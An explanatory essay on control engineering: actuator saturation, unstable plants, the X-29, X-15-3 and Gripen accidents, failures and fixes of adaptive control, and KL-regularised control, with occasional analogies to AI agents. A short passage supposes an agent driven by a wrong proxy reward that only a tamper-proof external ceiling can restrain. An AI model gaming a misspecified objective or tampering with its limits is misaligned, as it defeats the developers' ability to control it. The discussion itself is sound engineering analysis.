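Mishra, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation*, evaluated back-calculation on a simulated robot joint with a low limit, a short delay and a lightly damped motor. They concluded that anti-windup is essential once the limit is active, but they present that comparison in plots, and their main numbers compare ways of choosing gains. Across many random versions of the simulated joint, with different limits, delays and sensor noise, an automatic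 search for gains gave a median tracking error of 0.470, compared with 0.687 for gains chosen by hand, while median overshoot rose from zero to 1%. A screening step rejected 11.6% of randomly drawn gains before the full evaluation.

The search raised the integral gain from 1 to 25, high enough that the controller would wind up very quickly without protection. Mishra and colleagues also warn that a search that counts only tracking error tends to select aggressive gains that exploit saturation, so their score adds penalties for effort and for time spent at the limit. The actuator limit stops the joint from receiving more than it can take, while the effort penalty makes the search less likely to choose gains that rely on that limit.

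### When a limit removes stability

Windup is a fault in the controller, and a better controller fixes it, but for some plants no controller can compensate for the actuator's limits.

The unstable plant from the LQR example, dx/dt = x + u, cannot always be stabilized if its actuator can deliver at most 1 in either direction. When x is above 1, even the strongest correction, u = −1, leaves dx/dt positive, so the error grows whatever the controller does. Full effort brings x back from 0.99, but from 1.01 x still reaches 2 after about 4.6 time units and continues to grow exponentially.

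Tuning does not change this boundary. An LQR with a very heavy effort penalty uses a gain of 2 on this plant, so at x = 1 it commands an effort of 2. The actuator delivers only 1, half the command, which is exactly the limit of the guaranteed gain margin. A lighter penalty gives a higher gain and a wider margin, but the controller then commands more effort at the same error, so it still reaches the limit of its margin at x = 1. Only a stronger actuator or a less unstable plant would move the boundary outward. Disturbances reduce the error the controller can recover from. If a steady wind adds 0.3 to dx/dt, the error must be below 0.7.

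A rate limit imposes a similar boundary. Suppose the actuator can deliver any effort but can change it by at most 1 per unit of time. Differentiating the plant's equation shows that dx/dt changes at a rate equal to dx/dt plus the rate of change of u. This is the same equation as before, with dx/dt in place of x and the rate of change of u in place of u. Once the error is growing faster than 1 per unit of time, the actuator can never stop it from growing.

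Plants that don't grow exponentially when left alone are easier to control, but a controller designed without regard to the actuator limit can still fail to stabilize them. In a chain of integrators, each quantity is the rate of change of the one before it. A force on a frictionless cart acts through two integrators, since it changes the velocity and the velocity changes the position. If the command sets how fast the force changes, there are three. In 1969 the control theorist A. T. Fuller proved that with three or more integrators, no linear controller with a clipped output can stabilize the plant from every starting point.

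A rough calculation shows that a chain of three integrators can become unstable when its actuator reaches its limit. Without a limit, every error dies away smoothly under a linear controller that commands −(x + 3v + 3a), where x, v and a are the position, velocity and acceleration. If the actuator delivers only a fraction of each command, the loop remains stable as long as that fraction exceeds one ninth. A large enough swing pushes the fraction below one ninth, so the swing grows and the fraction falls further. A chain of two integrators has no such threshold, because a suitable linear controller stabilises it at any fraction above zero.

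Héctor Sussmann, Eduardo Sontag and Yudi Yang proved in 1994 that a bounded controller can recover a linear plant from any starting point if no part of the plant grows exponentially on its own and the commands can influence every part that does not settle on its own. One of their designs extends Andrew Teel's 1992 method, in which the controller clips its own signals at several stages. For the cart, it would clip the position term, add the velocity term, clip the sum, and so on. This prevents a large position error from overwhelming the terms that damp the motion.

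### Stein's case for spare capacity

Gunter Stein thought that control engineers knew these facts but did not take them seriously enough. In *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture published as Stein (2003), he argued that unstable plants are harder to control by an amount engineers can calculate, and that any controller for an unstable plant is safe only within some region.

His calculation starts from the sensitivity S(ω) = 1/(1 + L(ω)), where L is the loop response from the discussion of the LQR's margins. The size of S is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. Below 1, feedback helps, and above 1 it makes matters worse. Hendrik Bode's integral, in the form that covers unstable plants, fixes the total:

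∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (the sum of the plant's unstable growth rates),

with the integral running over all frequencies from zero up. For a stable plant the right-hand side is zero, so every improvement at one frequency costs an equal deterioration at others. Stein compared the designer to a ditch digger who moves dirt around and never gets rid of any. For an unstable plant the total is positive, which means that there is more deterioration than improvement, whatever the controller.

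This adds another condition to the LQR's guarantee. Kalman's inequality, |1 + L| ≥ 1, is equivalent to |S| never exceeding 1. Bode's integral rules that out for an unstable plant whenever the plant and the controller both have finite bandwidth, as all real hardware does. Bandwidth is the range of frequencies over which a device responds faithfully. The guarantee can hold approximately over the frequencies that matter, but no physical loop satisfies it at every frequency.

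If all the useful action has to happen below some frequency Ω, the worst amplification is at least e^(πp/Ω) for a plant with one growth rate p. Stein illustrated this with a stick balanced on a hand. Shorter sticks fall faster, and he put human bandwidth at around 2 Hz. The formula then gives:

| Length of stick | Growth rate p, per second | Worst amplification, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3.1 | 2.2 |
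| 30 cm | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 10 cm | 9.9 | 12 |

With an amplification of 12, the slightest imperfection in the person's response is enough to drop the stick.

The X-29 was an experimental jet with forward-swept wings. At some speeds, an uncorrected deviation grew at a rate of 6 per second, doubling every 0.12 seconds. Fuselage flexing and the sampling rate of the computers limited the bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. Stein calculated that no controller could keep the worst amplification below about 1.75 and still give the pilot good control at low frequencies. The military required a phase margin of 45 degrees, which several design teams failed to reach, and a prototype based on the integral reached 35. The X-29 flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement. It then completed 374 test flights without an accident, so a thin margin can be manageable when everyone knows about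 it.

Saturation reduces the margin when the pilot needs it. A rate-limited actuator cannot follow large, fast commands, so usable bandwidth is lower for large motions. If bandwidth falls from 40 to 10 radians per second on an aircraft like the X-29, the minimum amplification in the formula rises from 1.6 to 6.6. In Stein's simulation of an X-29 controller with rate limits, the aircraft responded normally to small commands but went out of control when the commands were only slightly larger.

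Stein's most serious example was the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, though he stressed that his account was simplified. At low power the reactor was unstable because more steam in its cooling channels raised the power, which produced more steam. The instability was mild, comparable to balancing a stick about three metres long. But the operators had withdrawn almost all of the control rods, leaving six to eight where the rules required at least 30. When the power began to climb, the control system inserted the available rods at full speed, which was too slow. Written rules forbade running the reactor at such low power for long, and the operators had switched off circuits that would have shut it down automatically. Stein asked why the designers had relied on written rules instead of hardware that enforced them.

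### The loss of the X-15-3

In June 1959 the US Air Force ordered an experimental control system for the X-15. The aircraft flew from dense air almost into space, and the same movement of its tail had a huge effect in dense air and almost none near space. No fixed gain could be ideal for both. The new system, the Minneapolis-Honeywell MH-96, was adaptive: it adjusted its own gain in flight. It raised the gain until the tail surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then tried to hold it near that point.

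The MH-96 first flew in December 1961, on the third of three X-15s, and worked well for most of its 65 flights. NASA reported that it was better than the fixed-gain systems on the other two aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere, because it damped unwanted motion earlier during re-entry. Its designers also did not need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately in advance.

Its weakness was the signal that controlled the gain. The gain changer measured the system's oscillation within a certain range of frequencies and turned the gain down when the oscillation grew. A large or rapid command from the pilot could saturate the electronics, which kept the gain changer from detecting the oscillation. The gain then rose when it should have fallen. The loop became unstable, and the oscillation grew until the actuators reached their maximum rate, where it sustained itself in what engineers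 call a limit cycle. The X-15 also used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so saturation in one could take away control of the other.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the aircraft above 260,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight for NASA. A minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft slowly drifted sideways. Adams's main attitude display was in a rarely used mode, and the evidence suggests he responded to it as if it were in the normal one. Ground control told him he was in "real good shape" about half a minute before he reported a spin at hypersonic speed.

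The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, driving the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only fatal accident involving a crewed aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

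Researchers disagree about how much adaptation was to blame. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky treat the controller as the main cause. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, modelling the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, dived into a spin and developed a limit cycle, much as the real one had. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller whose stability has been proved, the aircraft completed the same flight safely. They concluded that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe, "without a single exception".

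Their replacement controller handles the actuator's limit much as back-calculation does. It estimates how much of the error comes from saturation and leaves that part out when it adapts. Their work is good evidence that an adaptive controller can cope with a saturated actuator, but weaker evidence about the cause of the crash. Dydek and colleagues worked from a radio transcript without the recorded flight data, and they assumed the 80% loss. Their simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin, whereas the real one recovered before it broke up.

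The later NASA reviews spread the blame more widely. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, examined reconstructed flight data and pointed to failures in the electrical power, instruments and flight control system, and to oversights in cockpit design. Barshi and colleagues criticised managers for not requiring the experiment's equipment to be tested, and judged that Adams would very likely have survived if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. But they still attributed the aircraft's destruction to the limit cycle, and thought that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented it.

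These accounts are easier to reconcile if the spin and the break-up have separate explanations. A fixed-gain X-15 with the same electrical fault, display and reassurance from the ground might well have spun too. The break-up is harder to explain without a gain changer that could set the wrong gain during saturation. So the main criticism of the MH-96 is that it prevented a recovery that was still possible, although it may also have contributed to the trouble beforehand.

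### The Gripen crashes

The Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, is aerodynamically unstable by design, which improves its performance but requires a computer to stabilise it continuously. Stein put the growth rate of this instability at about half that of the X-29. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989, on one of its first test flights, after oscillations in which the control surfaces reached their rate limits. Engineers redesigned the control laws. On 8 August 1993 the same pilot lost control of the first production Gripen while flying it at a festival in Stockholm, and it crashed on an island in the middle of the city.

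*Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board (SHK), found that flaws in the control system had caused both crashes. In the second, the pilot was coming out of a slow, steep turn at about 300 km/h. He moved the stick to roll level, as he had in rehearsal that morning. This time the stick started slightly to the right of centre and briefly reached its stop, and the aircraft rolled faster than he expected. When he corrected, the control surfaces began to move at their maximum rate.

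From then on, the aircraft responded later and later to the stick. The pilot's corrections were out of step with the motion and made it larger, which is called a pilot-induced oscillation. The stabilising system used the same surfaces and had the same problem. When the pilot pulled the stick back to level the aircraft, the delay made the stabilising system command a movement in the same direction, and the nose reared up. He pushed the stick fully forward, but by then the surfaces could not move far or fast enough to bring the nose down. The aircraft was out of control about 2.5 seconds after the roll began. The pilot ejected unhurt, and about 15 people on the ground reported injuries, most of them fairly minor.

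SHK officially attributed the accident to an imbalance in the control system, which let the pilot command more than the surfaces could deliver in time. The small stick moved freely against a spring, and the pilot could not feel through it how close the surfaces were to their limits. In older aircraft, a mechanical connection had given pilots some of that information. SHK described the Gripen's handling as essentially binary, because the aircraft behaved normally until it suddenly became uncontrollable.

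The Gripen had a rate saturation warning that came on when the surfaces had been moving at full speed for some time, so that a test pilot could ease off. To reduce false alarms, engineers had added a one-second delay to all of the aircraft's warnings without analysing the effect on each one. With the system's other delays, the warning took about two seconds and came too late for the pilot to act. During an evaluation that spring, test pilots had found the warning distracting and noticed no loss of handling when it came on, so they recommended toning it down or removing it.

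Saab's engineers had already seen in simulated landings that the Gripen became extremely hard to fly once its wing surfaces spent more than about 2% of the time at their rate limit. They also knew that large stick movements could cause a loss of control, but they judged the margin sufficient because pilots would not normally fly that way. SHK called that judgement reasonable but thought that what was known about rate limits should have led to a deeper analysis. It also noted that pilots moved the stick less in the simulator than in real flight, so the tests had probably understated how often saturation would occur.

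After the crash, Saab and the Swedish defence procurement agency proposed softening the aircraft's response to the stick and removing the delay from the warning. Stein reports that the next redesign succeeded.

### When a ceiling is safe

A ceiling on effort is safe if the controller's design accounts for it and the plant stays safe when the controller reaches it. A home heat pump with anti-windup usually meets both conditions. On an exceptionally cold night it runs at full power, the room gets chilly, and the temperature recovers in the morning. Anti-windup alone could not have made the Gripen safe, because that aircraft needed continuous control effort to stay in the air. Its designers had to restrict the pilot's commands to keep some movement of the control surfaces in reserve for the stabilising system.

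An effort penalty alone doesn't create this problem. If its model is right, a penalised controller still uses as much effort as stability requires, like the LQR on the unstable plant. An actuator limit caps the effort even when stability requires more.

Ali and colleagues limit how fast their hotel valves can move, so a fully open valve takes 50 minutes to close. This is probably harmless in a hotel, where rooms warm up slowly and the warming doesn't accelerate on its own. An AI agent with a fixed budget of actions usually has no growth rate to calculate, so only the mechanism carries over. An agent that runs out of actions halfway through moving a company's records between two databases could leave them in a worse state than if it had never started, especially if it planned the job as though it had no limit. Its developers could tell it the limit in advance and set aside some of the budget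 for undoing unfinished work, much as an aircraft designer reserves control authority for the stabilising system.

A ceiling's inflexibility becomes an advantage when the objective is wrong. A large enough proxy reward can outweigh any fixed penalty, but no reward can get an agent past a ceiling that developers enforce from outside and that the agent cannot tamper with.

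## Error bands and controllers that tune themselves, from 1960

An actuator limit restrains a controller when the error is large, and an error band does so when the error is small, where a correction can do more harm than good.

### Why engineers leave small errors alone

Suppose the heat-pump room is at exactly 20 °C, but the thermometer's readings scatter around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. A thermostat with a gain of 0.5 treats each misreading as a real error, so it heats and cools the room unnecessarily. This wastes electricity and wears out the compressor. It also makes the room's temperature vary with a standard deviation of about 0.12 °C, when it would otherwise have stayed constant. With a dead zone of half a degree on either side, the thermostat would react to only about one reading in 80.

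A real error of 0.4 °C gets no response either. Engineers accept this if the occupants can't feel the difference. The band has to be wider than the noise but narrower than the smallest error anyone minds. If the noise is too large for that, engineers need a less noisy thermometer.

### Bands that cause oscillation

Integral action keeps changing the command until the error is zero, which causes trouble when the actuator can't make small corrections. For example, a sticking hot-water valve might stay still until the command differs from its position by 10 percentage points, then jump to the commanded position. Suppose the room needs the valve 43% open, and the valve is at 40%. For simplicity, the error is the missing 3 points, and the command changes by a tenth of the error every minute.

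The command rises by 0.3 points a minute and reaches 50% after 33 minutes. The valve then jumps to 50%, which is 7 points too far. The command falls by 0.7 points a minute and reaches 40% 14 minutes later, when the valve jumps back. The cycle repeats about every 48 minutes. Engineers call this hunting. The valve's average opening is exactly 43%, so the integral action removes the error on average. Halving the integral gain doubles the length of each cycle but doesn't change the size of the jumps.

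The cause resembles integral windup, since the controller accumulates error while the actuator isn't moving. An actuator with a dead zone can produce a similar cycle, because the command has to cross the whole dead zone before the actuator reverses. One remedy is to add a second band in the controller. If the controller stops accumulating whenever the error is within 5 points, the valve stays at 40% and the room stays 3 points short.

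### The MIT rule

An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs, as the X-15's MH-96 did with its gain. Of the classical controllers, it is the most like a trained agent. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, argues that practitioners have had good reason to distrust adaptive control, and includes the MIT rule among its failures.

Engineers at MIT developed this rule around 1960. The designer specifies how the plant should ideally respond, and e is the difference between the actual and the ideal output. The rule changes an adjustable parameter θ in whichever direction reduces the squared error:

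dθ/dt = −γ e · ∂e/∂θ,

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. This is gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, applied to a plant while it is operating.

For example, let a plant follow y″ + y′ + y = θR, where R is a constant target and the correct θ is 1. Once the plant has settled, y equals θR, so a unit change in θ changes the error by R. The rule becomes dθ/dt = −γR(y − R). The loop formed by these two equations is stable only if γR² is less than 1. With γ = 0.1, the loop is stable for a target of 3 but unstable for a target of 4.

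The rule relies on the settled effect of θ, but the plant needs time to settle. If θ changes as fast as the plant responds, the rule keeps correcting an error that its earlier corrections have already dealt with. The target appears in both the error and the gradient, so doubling it makes adaptation four times as fast. A controller could therefore pass every test with small targets and then fail with a large one. Dividing the right-hand side by 1 + R² keeps the loop stable for any target, as long as γ is below 1.

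### Bursting

Slow adaptation can fail too, sometimes after a long period in which the controller seems to work perfectly. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives a very simple example. The plant's next output is θ₀y + a + u, where y is the present output, u is the command and a is a constant push that the designer has left out of the model. The controller estimates θ₀ from the data and chooses the command that would bring the next output to a target y₀ if there were no push. Let θ₀ be 1.5, the target 1 and the push 1.1. A burst then develops as follows:

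1. The output is nearly constant, so every measurement repeats the last one. The data cannot separate the push from an error in the estimate, and the estimate drifts from 1.5 towards 2.6, the value at which the model without a push fits perfectly.
2. The output moves closer to its target as this happens, because the wrong estimate compensates for the push. Anyone watching the output would think that the controller was improving.
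3. When the estimate passes about 2.5, the loop becomes unstable. Each deviation from the target comes back reversed and slightly larger.
4. The large swings are informative. At an output of 3, the push accounts for an error of only 0.37 in the estimate, and at −3 for an equal error in the opposite direction. The estimate moves back towards 1.5, the loop calms down and the drift begins again.

With Åström's push of 0.9, the loop stays stable. But the error in the estimate depends on the push divided by the target, so when the target is 0.01, a push of 0.011 is enough to make the loop unstable.

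Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved a general version of this. For a wide class of estimators, as the disturbance shrinks to zero, the worst error during a burst approaches a nonzero constant that depends on how large the signals are and how wide a range of parameters the designer considers possible. In one simulation, the disturbance never exceeded 0.5. For 85 time units the target signal was faint and the disturbance acted like strong damping, which drove the feedback parameter from its correct value of −1 towards +4. When the disturbance stopped and the target rose, the output burst because the loop was unstable without the extra damping, and the bursts kept recurring.

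Tsakalis attributes bursting to the estimator's objective, regardless of the algorithm. Minimising prediction error does not rule out dangerous parameters if they fit the available data as well as safe ones do.

### Rohrs's counterexample

By the late 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable, assuming no disturbances and a plant whose basic structure was known. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what could happen without those assumptions. In their example, the controller treats the plant as a first-order system, but the real plant also has dynamics that die away about 15 times faster than the modeled part. A designer might easily ignore these dynamics, yet they make the plant unstable if the feedback gain exceeds about 17, while the simplified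 plant would be stable at any gain.

An oscillating target signal caused one failure. At 16.1 radians per second, the hidden dynamics delayed the response by half a cycle, so the adaptation pushed in the wrong direction and the loop became unstable. The loop stayed stable when the target oscillated at 8 radians per second, even though the oscillation was slightly larger.

Disturbances were a worse problem. The adaptation rule multiplies the measured output by the error, and a sensor disturbance affects both, so the product contains the disturbance squared, which never averages out to zero. If the target is zero, the rule for the feedback gain K is simply

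dK/dt = (measured output)²,

and K can only rise. Rohrs and colleagues simulated this with a constant disturbance of 3. The output seemed settled for a long time while the gain crept up, and then the loop became unstable. They noted that a smaller disturbance only delays the failure, by a factor that grows with the square of the reduction. For their plant, a calculation that assumes slow drift gives these times:

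| Constant disturbance | Time for the gain to rise from 0.65 to 17 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13 minutes |
| 0.3 | 22 hours |
| 0.03 | 3 months |

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". The first version of their paper, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), contained simulation errors that Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotovic helped identify, but correcting them did not change the conclusion.

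Others thought the counterexample went too far. Anderson describes it as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control. Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, points out that a different starting gain or target frequency can make the loop stable. That is a fair reply to the problem with the oscillating target, and Rohrs and colleagues themselves said that limits on the target signal could alleviate it. It is a weaker reply to the drift, because no designer can keep every disturbance out of a sensor. The counterexample is convincing evidence against adaptation rules with nothing to stop the drift, but it doesn't show that every adaptive controller must fail.

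### Three ways to stop the drift

Sanei and French (2004), in *Towards a performance theory of robust adaptive control*, compare remedies on a plant with one state. In its simplest form, the plant is

dx/dt = θx + u + d,

where x is the error, d is a disturbance and θ is an unknown growth rate. The controller sends u = −(1 + θ̂)x, where θ̂ is its estimate of θ, and it updates the estimate by dθ̂/dt = x². As in Rohrs's example, the estimate can only rise. There are three standard modifications:

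- A dead zone on adaptation keeps dθ̂/dt = x² while |x| is above a threshold D, and sets it to zero otherwise.
- Leakage uses dθ̂/dt = x² − σ(θ̂ − θ_def), which pulls the estimate towards a default value θ_def at a rate set by σ.
- Projection keeps dθ̂/dt = x² until the estimate reaches a maximum, θ_max, and then holds it there.

Suppose that θ is 2. The loop is then stable only if the estimate stays above 1. The table shows where the loop ends up if the estimate starts at 2 and the error at 0.1 or less:

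| Rule | Estimate and error, steady disturbance of 0.1 | Estimate and error, no disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| No modification | rises without limit; error tends to 0 | 2; 0 |
| Dead zone, D = 0.1 | 2; 0.1 | 2; 0 |
| Leakage, σ = 0.01, default 0 | 1.75; 0.13 | 1; 0.1 |
| Projection, maximum 5 | 5; 0.025 | 2; 0 |

Judged by error alone, the unmodified rule looks best. In *Bounded Error Adaptive Control Part II*, Narendra and Peterson (1981) also found that, in a simulation without a dead zone, the output error tended to zero while the parameters grew without bound. On real hardware, hidden dynamics would eventually make such a loop unstable.

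Peterson and Narendra (1982), in *Bounded error adaptive control*, proved that a dead zone keeps every signal in the loop bounded when a bounded disturbance corrupts the measurements. With a dead zone, the controller learns only when the error is too large for the disturbance to explain, so each period of learning brings the parameters closer to correct values. They had also shown in an earlier report that the total time spent learning is finite.

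The designer must know how large the disturbance can be, and the controller may never remove the remaining error, even if the disturbance disappears. A cautious threshold makes that error larger. In one of Narendra and Peterson's examples, the theory required a threshold of about 4.9, but a threshold of 2 also kept the parameters bounded and gave a smaller error. The guarantee also fails for a plant that changes over time. Tsakalis showed that the true parameters can move during a quiet period without producing any error for the estimator to detect. The next large signal then causes a burst.

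**Leakage.** Petros Ioannou proposed leakage, also called the σ-modification. Riedle, Cyr and Kokotovic (1984), in *Disturbance instabilities in an adaptive system*, found that it counteracts the drift caused by disturbances that occasionally switch value. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (1984) lists five ways adaptive loops become unstable and gives conditions under which a modified controller avoids all five.

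Gradient descent produces the leakage term when the objective includes a squared penalty for distance from the default. Developers of neural networks use the same term with a default of zero and call it weight decay, so here the mathematics is identical in control and machine learning. A KL penalty also pulls an agent towards a default, but it measures the distance between behaviours instead of parameters.

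Leakage doesn't need a known bound on the disturbance, but it is always active. In *A New Leakage Term in the Adaptive Law*, Blažič, Matko and Škrjanc point out that when the signals in the loop fade, only the leakage still acts, and the controller loses what it has learned. The balance between learning and leakage also depends on the size of the signals. If they all grow tenfold, the learning term grows a hundredfold while the leakage stays the same. They propose scaling the leakage with the signals, so that it weakens as the signals fade.

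Bursts can still occur with leakage because the leak pulls the estimate away from a safe value once the error is small. In the plant from the table, with no disturbance, the error quickly falls to almost nothing and the estimate leaks from 2 towards the default of 0. After about 70 time units the estimate passes 1 and the loop becomes unstable, but the error is still too small to notice. At about 160 time units the error shoots up to 0.6, which pushes the estimate back to a safe value, and the estimate starts to leak again. The next burst comes about 110 time units later and reaches 0.4. In this simple loop, the bursts gradually die out and leave a permanent error of 0.1. *Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with a σ-modification* (Hsu and Costa, 1987) showed that leakage alone can cause bursting.

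Here, a default of 1.5 would prevent these bursts, because it would keep the loop stable even if leakage erased everything the controller had learned. Leakage is therefore safest when the default would be an acceptable controller by itself.

Projection keeps the parameter estimate within a permitted range and leaves learning unchanged inside it, so the error can still go to zero when there is no disturbance. The designer, however, needs to know a range that includes the right parameters and excludes dangerous ones. Tsakalis's bursting simulation used projection, but its range for the feedback parameter, −4 to 4, included values that made the loop unstable. In another version, the controller used its measurements to narrow the range as it ran. The measurements from a burst then helped rule out the parameters that had caused it, and later bursts were much smaller.

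Sanei and French compared the dead zone and projection by the worst peaks in the error, the command and the command's rate of change. The dead zone performs better when the designer knows the disturbance well but allows far too wide a range for the parameters, while projection performs better when the designer greatly overestimates the disturbance. Either advantage can become arbitrarily large, so the choice depends on whether the designer knows more about the disturbance or the parameters.

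These remedies also work on Rohrs's plant. Nguyen calculated that a modification related to leakage, at strengths above 0.117, stabilises the plant in the limit of very fast adaptation, and that a strength of 0.426 gives a phase margin of 45 degrees. The plant's output then no longer follows the ideal response exactly.

### A band as the goal

In zone control, the controller tries to keep a measurement within a band instead of at a single target value. One example is an artificial pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes, which measures glucose with a sensor under the skin and adjusts an insulin pump. Insulin takes an hour or more to have its main effect, and the pump can't remove it once it's delivered. A controller that gave more insulin for every small rise could therefore push glucose dangerously low later.

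One commercial system, Control-IQ, predicts glucose half an hour ahead. If the prediction is between 112.5 and 160 mg/dL, the system keeps the patient's usual insulin rate. It gives less insulin if the prediction is below that band and more if it is above. Sue Brown and colleagues tested the system in a six-month randomised trial, published in 2019. The 112 people who used it spent 71% of their time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the usual clinical target range, compared with 61% before the trial. The 56 people in the comparison group, who had a sensor and a pump without this automatic control, stayed at 59%.

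The trial compared the whole system with ordinary pump treatment, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the band. But it shows that a controller can perform well without pursuing an exact target, and people who propose giving AI agents goals they can satisfy hope the same is true of those agents. The artificial pancreas has an advantage over them because doctors already know which glucose levels are safe.

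## Effort as departure from default behaviour: KL control, from 2005

Like leakage, KL control pulls a controller towards a default. It penalises the controller for making the plant behave differently from how it would if left alone. Researchers developed it in the mid-2000s for robots and other machines, and developers now use the same equation to tune language models.

### Paying to change the odds

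An ordinary controller sends a command, and the command changes the probabilities of what the plant does next. Emanuel Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, let the controller choose those probabilities directly. With no restriction, it would simply give the best state a probability of 1. So, as Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, explain, the controller has to pay for its choice. At each step it pays

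q(x) + KL(p‖p₀),

where q(x) is the cost of being in state x, p is the controller's choice of probabilities for the next state, and p₀ is the plant's behaviour when left alone.

The attraction was easier computation. Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x onwards. Normally, finding v means solving an equation with a minimum over all possible commands inside it. With a KL penalty the minimum has an exact solution, and z = exp(−v) obeys a linear equation:

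z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ p₀(x′|x) z(x′).

Hilbert Kappen, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, found a continuous-time version of this in 2005. His method can estimate the best push from simulations of the uncontrolled plant. It averages the random kicks at the start of each simulated path, giving more weight to paths that turned out well. This works badly if few uncontrolled paths turn out well. In Kappen's test, a particle had to pass through one of two gaps in a wall, and most of the uncontrolled paths hit the wall. Even 100,000 of these simulations left errors of up to about 6 in the estimated cost, while 100 simulations steered towards the gaps reduced the error to about 0.1.

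### Where squared effort comes from

Suppose the next state is ax + bu plus Gaussian noise with variance s². With no push, the next state y follows a bell curve centred on ax. A push u moves the centre by m = bu and leaves the width alone. The logarithm of the ratio between the two curves is

[(y − ax)² − (y − ax − m)²] / (2s²) = [2m(y − ax − m) + m²] / (2s²).

The KL divergence is the average of this over the pushed plant. There, y − ax − m is just the noise, which averages zero, so

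KL = m²/(2s²) = b²u²/(2s²).

This is the LQR's effort penalty, ru², with r = b²/(2s²). When u and b are both 1, the penalty is 0.5 nats if s is 1 and 50 nats if s is 0.1. The penalty depends on the size of the push in standard deviations of the plant's own noise. A push of 1 is an unremarkable one standard deviation in the first case and ten in the second.

The match is exact for a controller that can only push. A controller free to choose any probabilities would also narrow the bell curve. In continuous time, however, changing the size of the noise would make the KL divergence infinite, so the controller can only push. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, derived the squared penalty as this continuous-time limit of KL control.

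### A penalty weight set by noise

An engineer designing an LQR can choose r to reflect fuel, wear or anything else. In KL control, the engineer can choose only β, which multiplies the whole penalty, and the noise fixes the rest. If a plant has two valves and one of them is ten times noisier, the penalty for a push through the noisy valve is a hundred times smaller, even though an engineer might well prefer to use the precise one. Kappen noted this link between noise and the control penalty, and *The response field approach to path integral control* (2026) still lists it as a key condition of the method.

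The link is partly sensible, because a controller can save effort by using the noise. In Kappen's example, a particle at 0.5 is heading for a wall with narrow gaps at +1 and −1. Noise and control cost are both set to 1. With 2 time units left before the wall, the best controller pushes the particle gently back towards the middle, since the noise may carry it to either gap. With half a time unit left, it pushes firmly towards +1. A controller that ignored the noise would head for +1 from the start and waste effort counteracting random movements.

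The KL penalty grows without limit, though, as the noise approaches zero. *Well-Posed KL-Regularized Control via Wasserstein and Kalman-Wasserstein KL Divergences* (Stein, Datar and Ay, 2026) proposes an alternative based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. For a push, this penalty is b²u²/2, regardless of the noise. The next table applies both penalties to the heat-pump room. Squared error has a weight of 1, and s is the random variation in the room's temperature between readings.

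| Noise s | KL penalty for a push of 1 °C | Best gain with KL | Wasserstein penalty for the same push | Best gain with Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 °C | 50 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 °C | 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| none | infinite | 0 | 0.5 | 0.73 |

With noise of 0.01 °C, the KL controller takes about eight hours to halve an error simply because the room is very predictable.

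Stein and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a cart on a frictionless track and a pole balanced on a cart. As the noise fell, the KL controllers allowed large oscillations, while the Wasserstein ones damped them. As with the LQR, a very heavy penalty doesn't always switch control off, since an unstable plant still needs some. But Stein and colleagues discount future costs. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, an error that grows by 5% per step has a finite total cost, because 0.9 × 1.05² is less than 1. In the low-noise limit, the KL controller lets that error grow.

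They also suggest that their method gives engineers a principled way to choose the effort weights. It is at least less arbitrary than KL when the plant has little noise, although KL bases the weights on noise and their method bases them on distance, and neither has much to do with the price of fuel. For language models, a Wasserstein penalty would need a measure of the distance between two sentences, and there is no obvious one.

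### The reference policy, reweighted

The best policy under a KL penalty has a simple formula. Take a single choice between actions y with rewards R(y), a reference policy p₀ and a penalty weight β. The agent maximises

E[R] − β·KL(p‖p₀),

where E is the average under its own policy p. Define a candidate policy

p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β ln(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

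β ln Z − β·KL(p‖p*).

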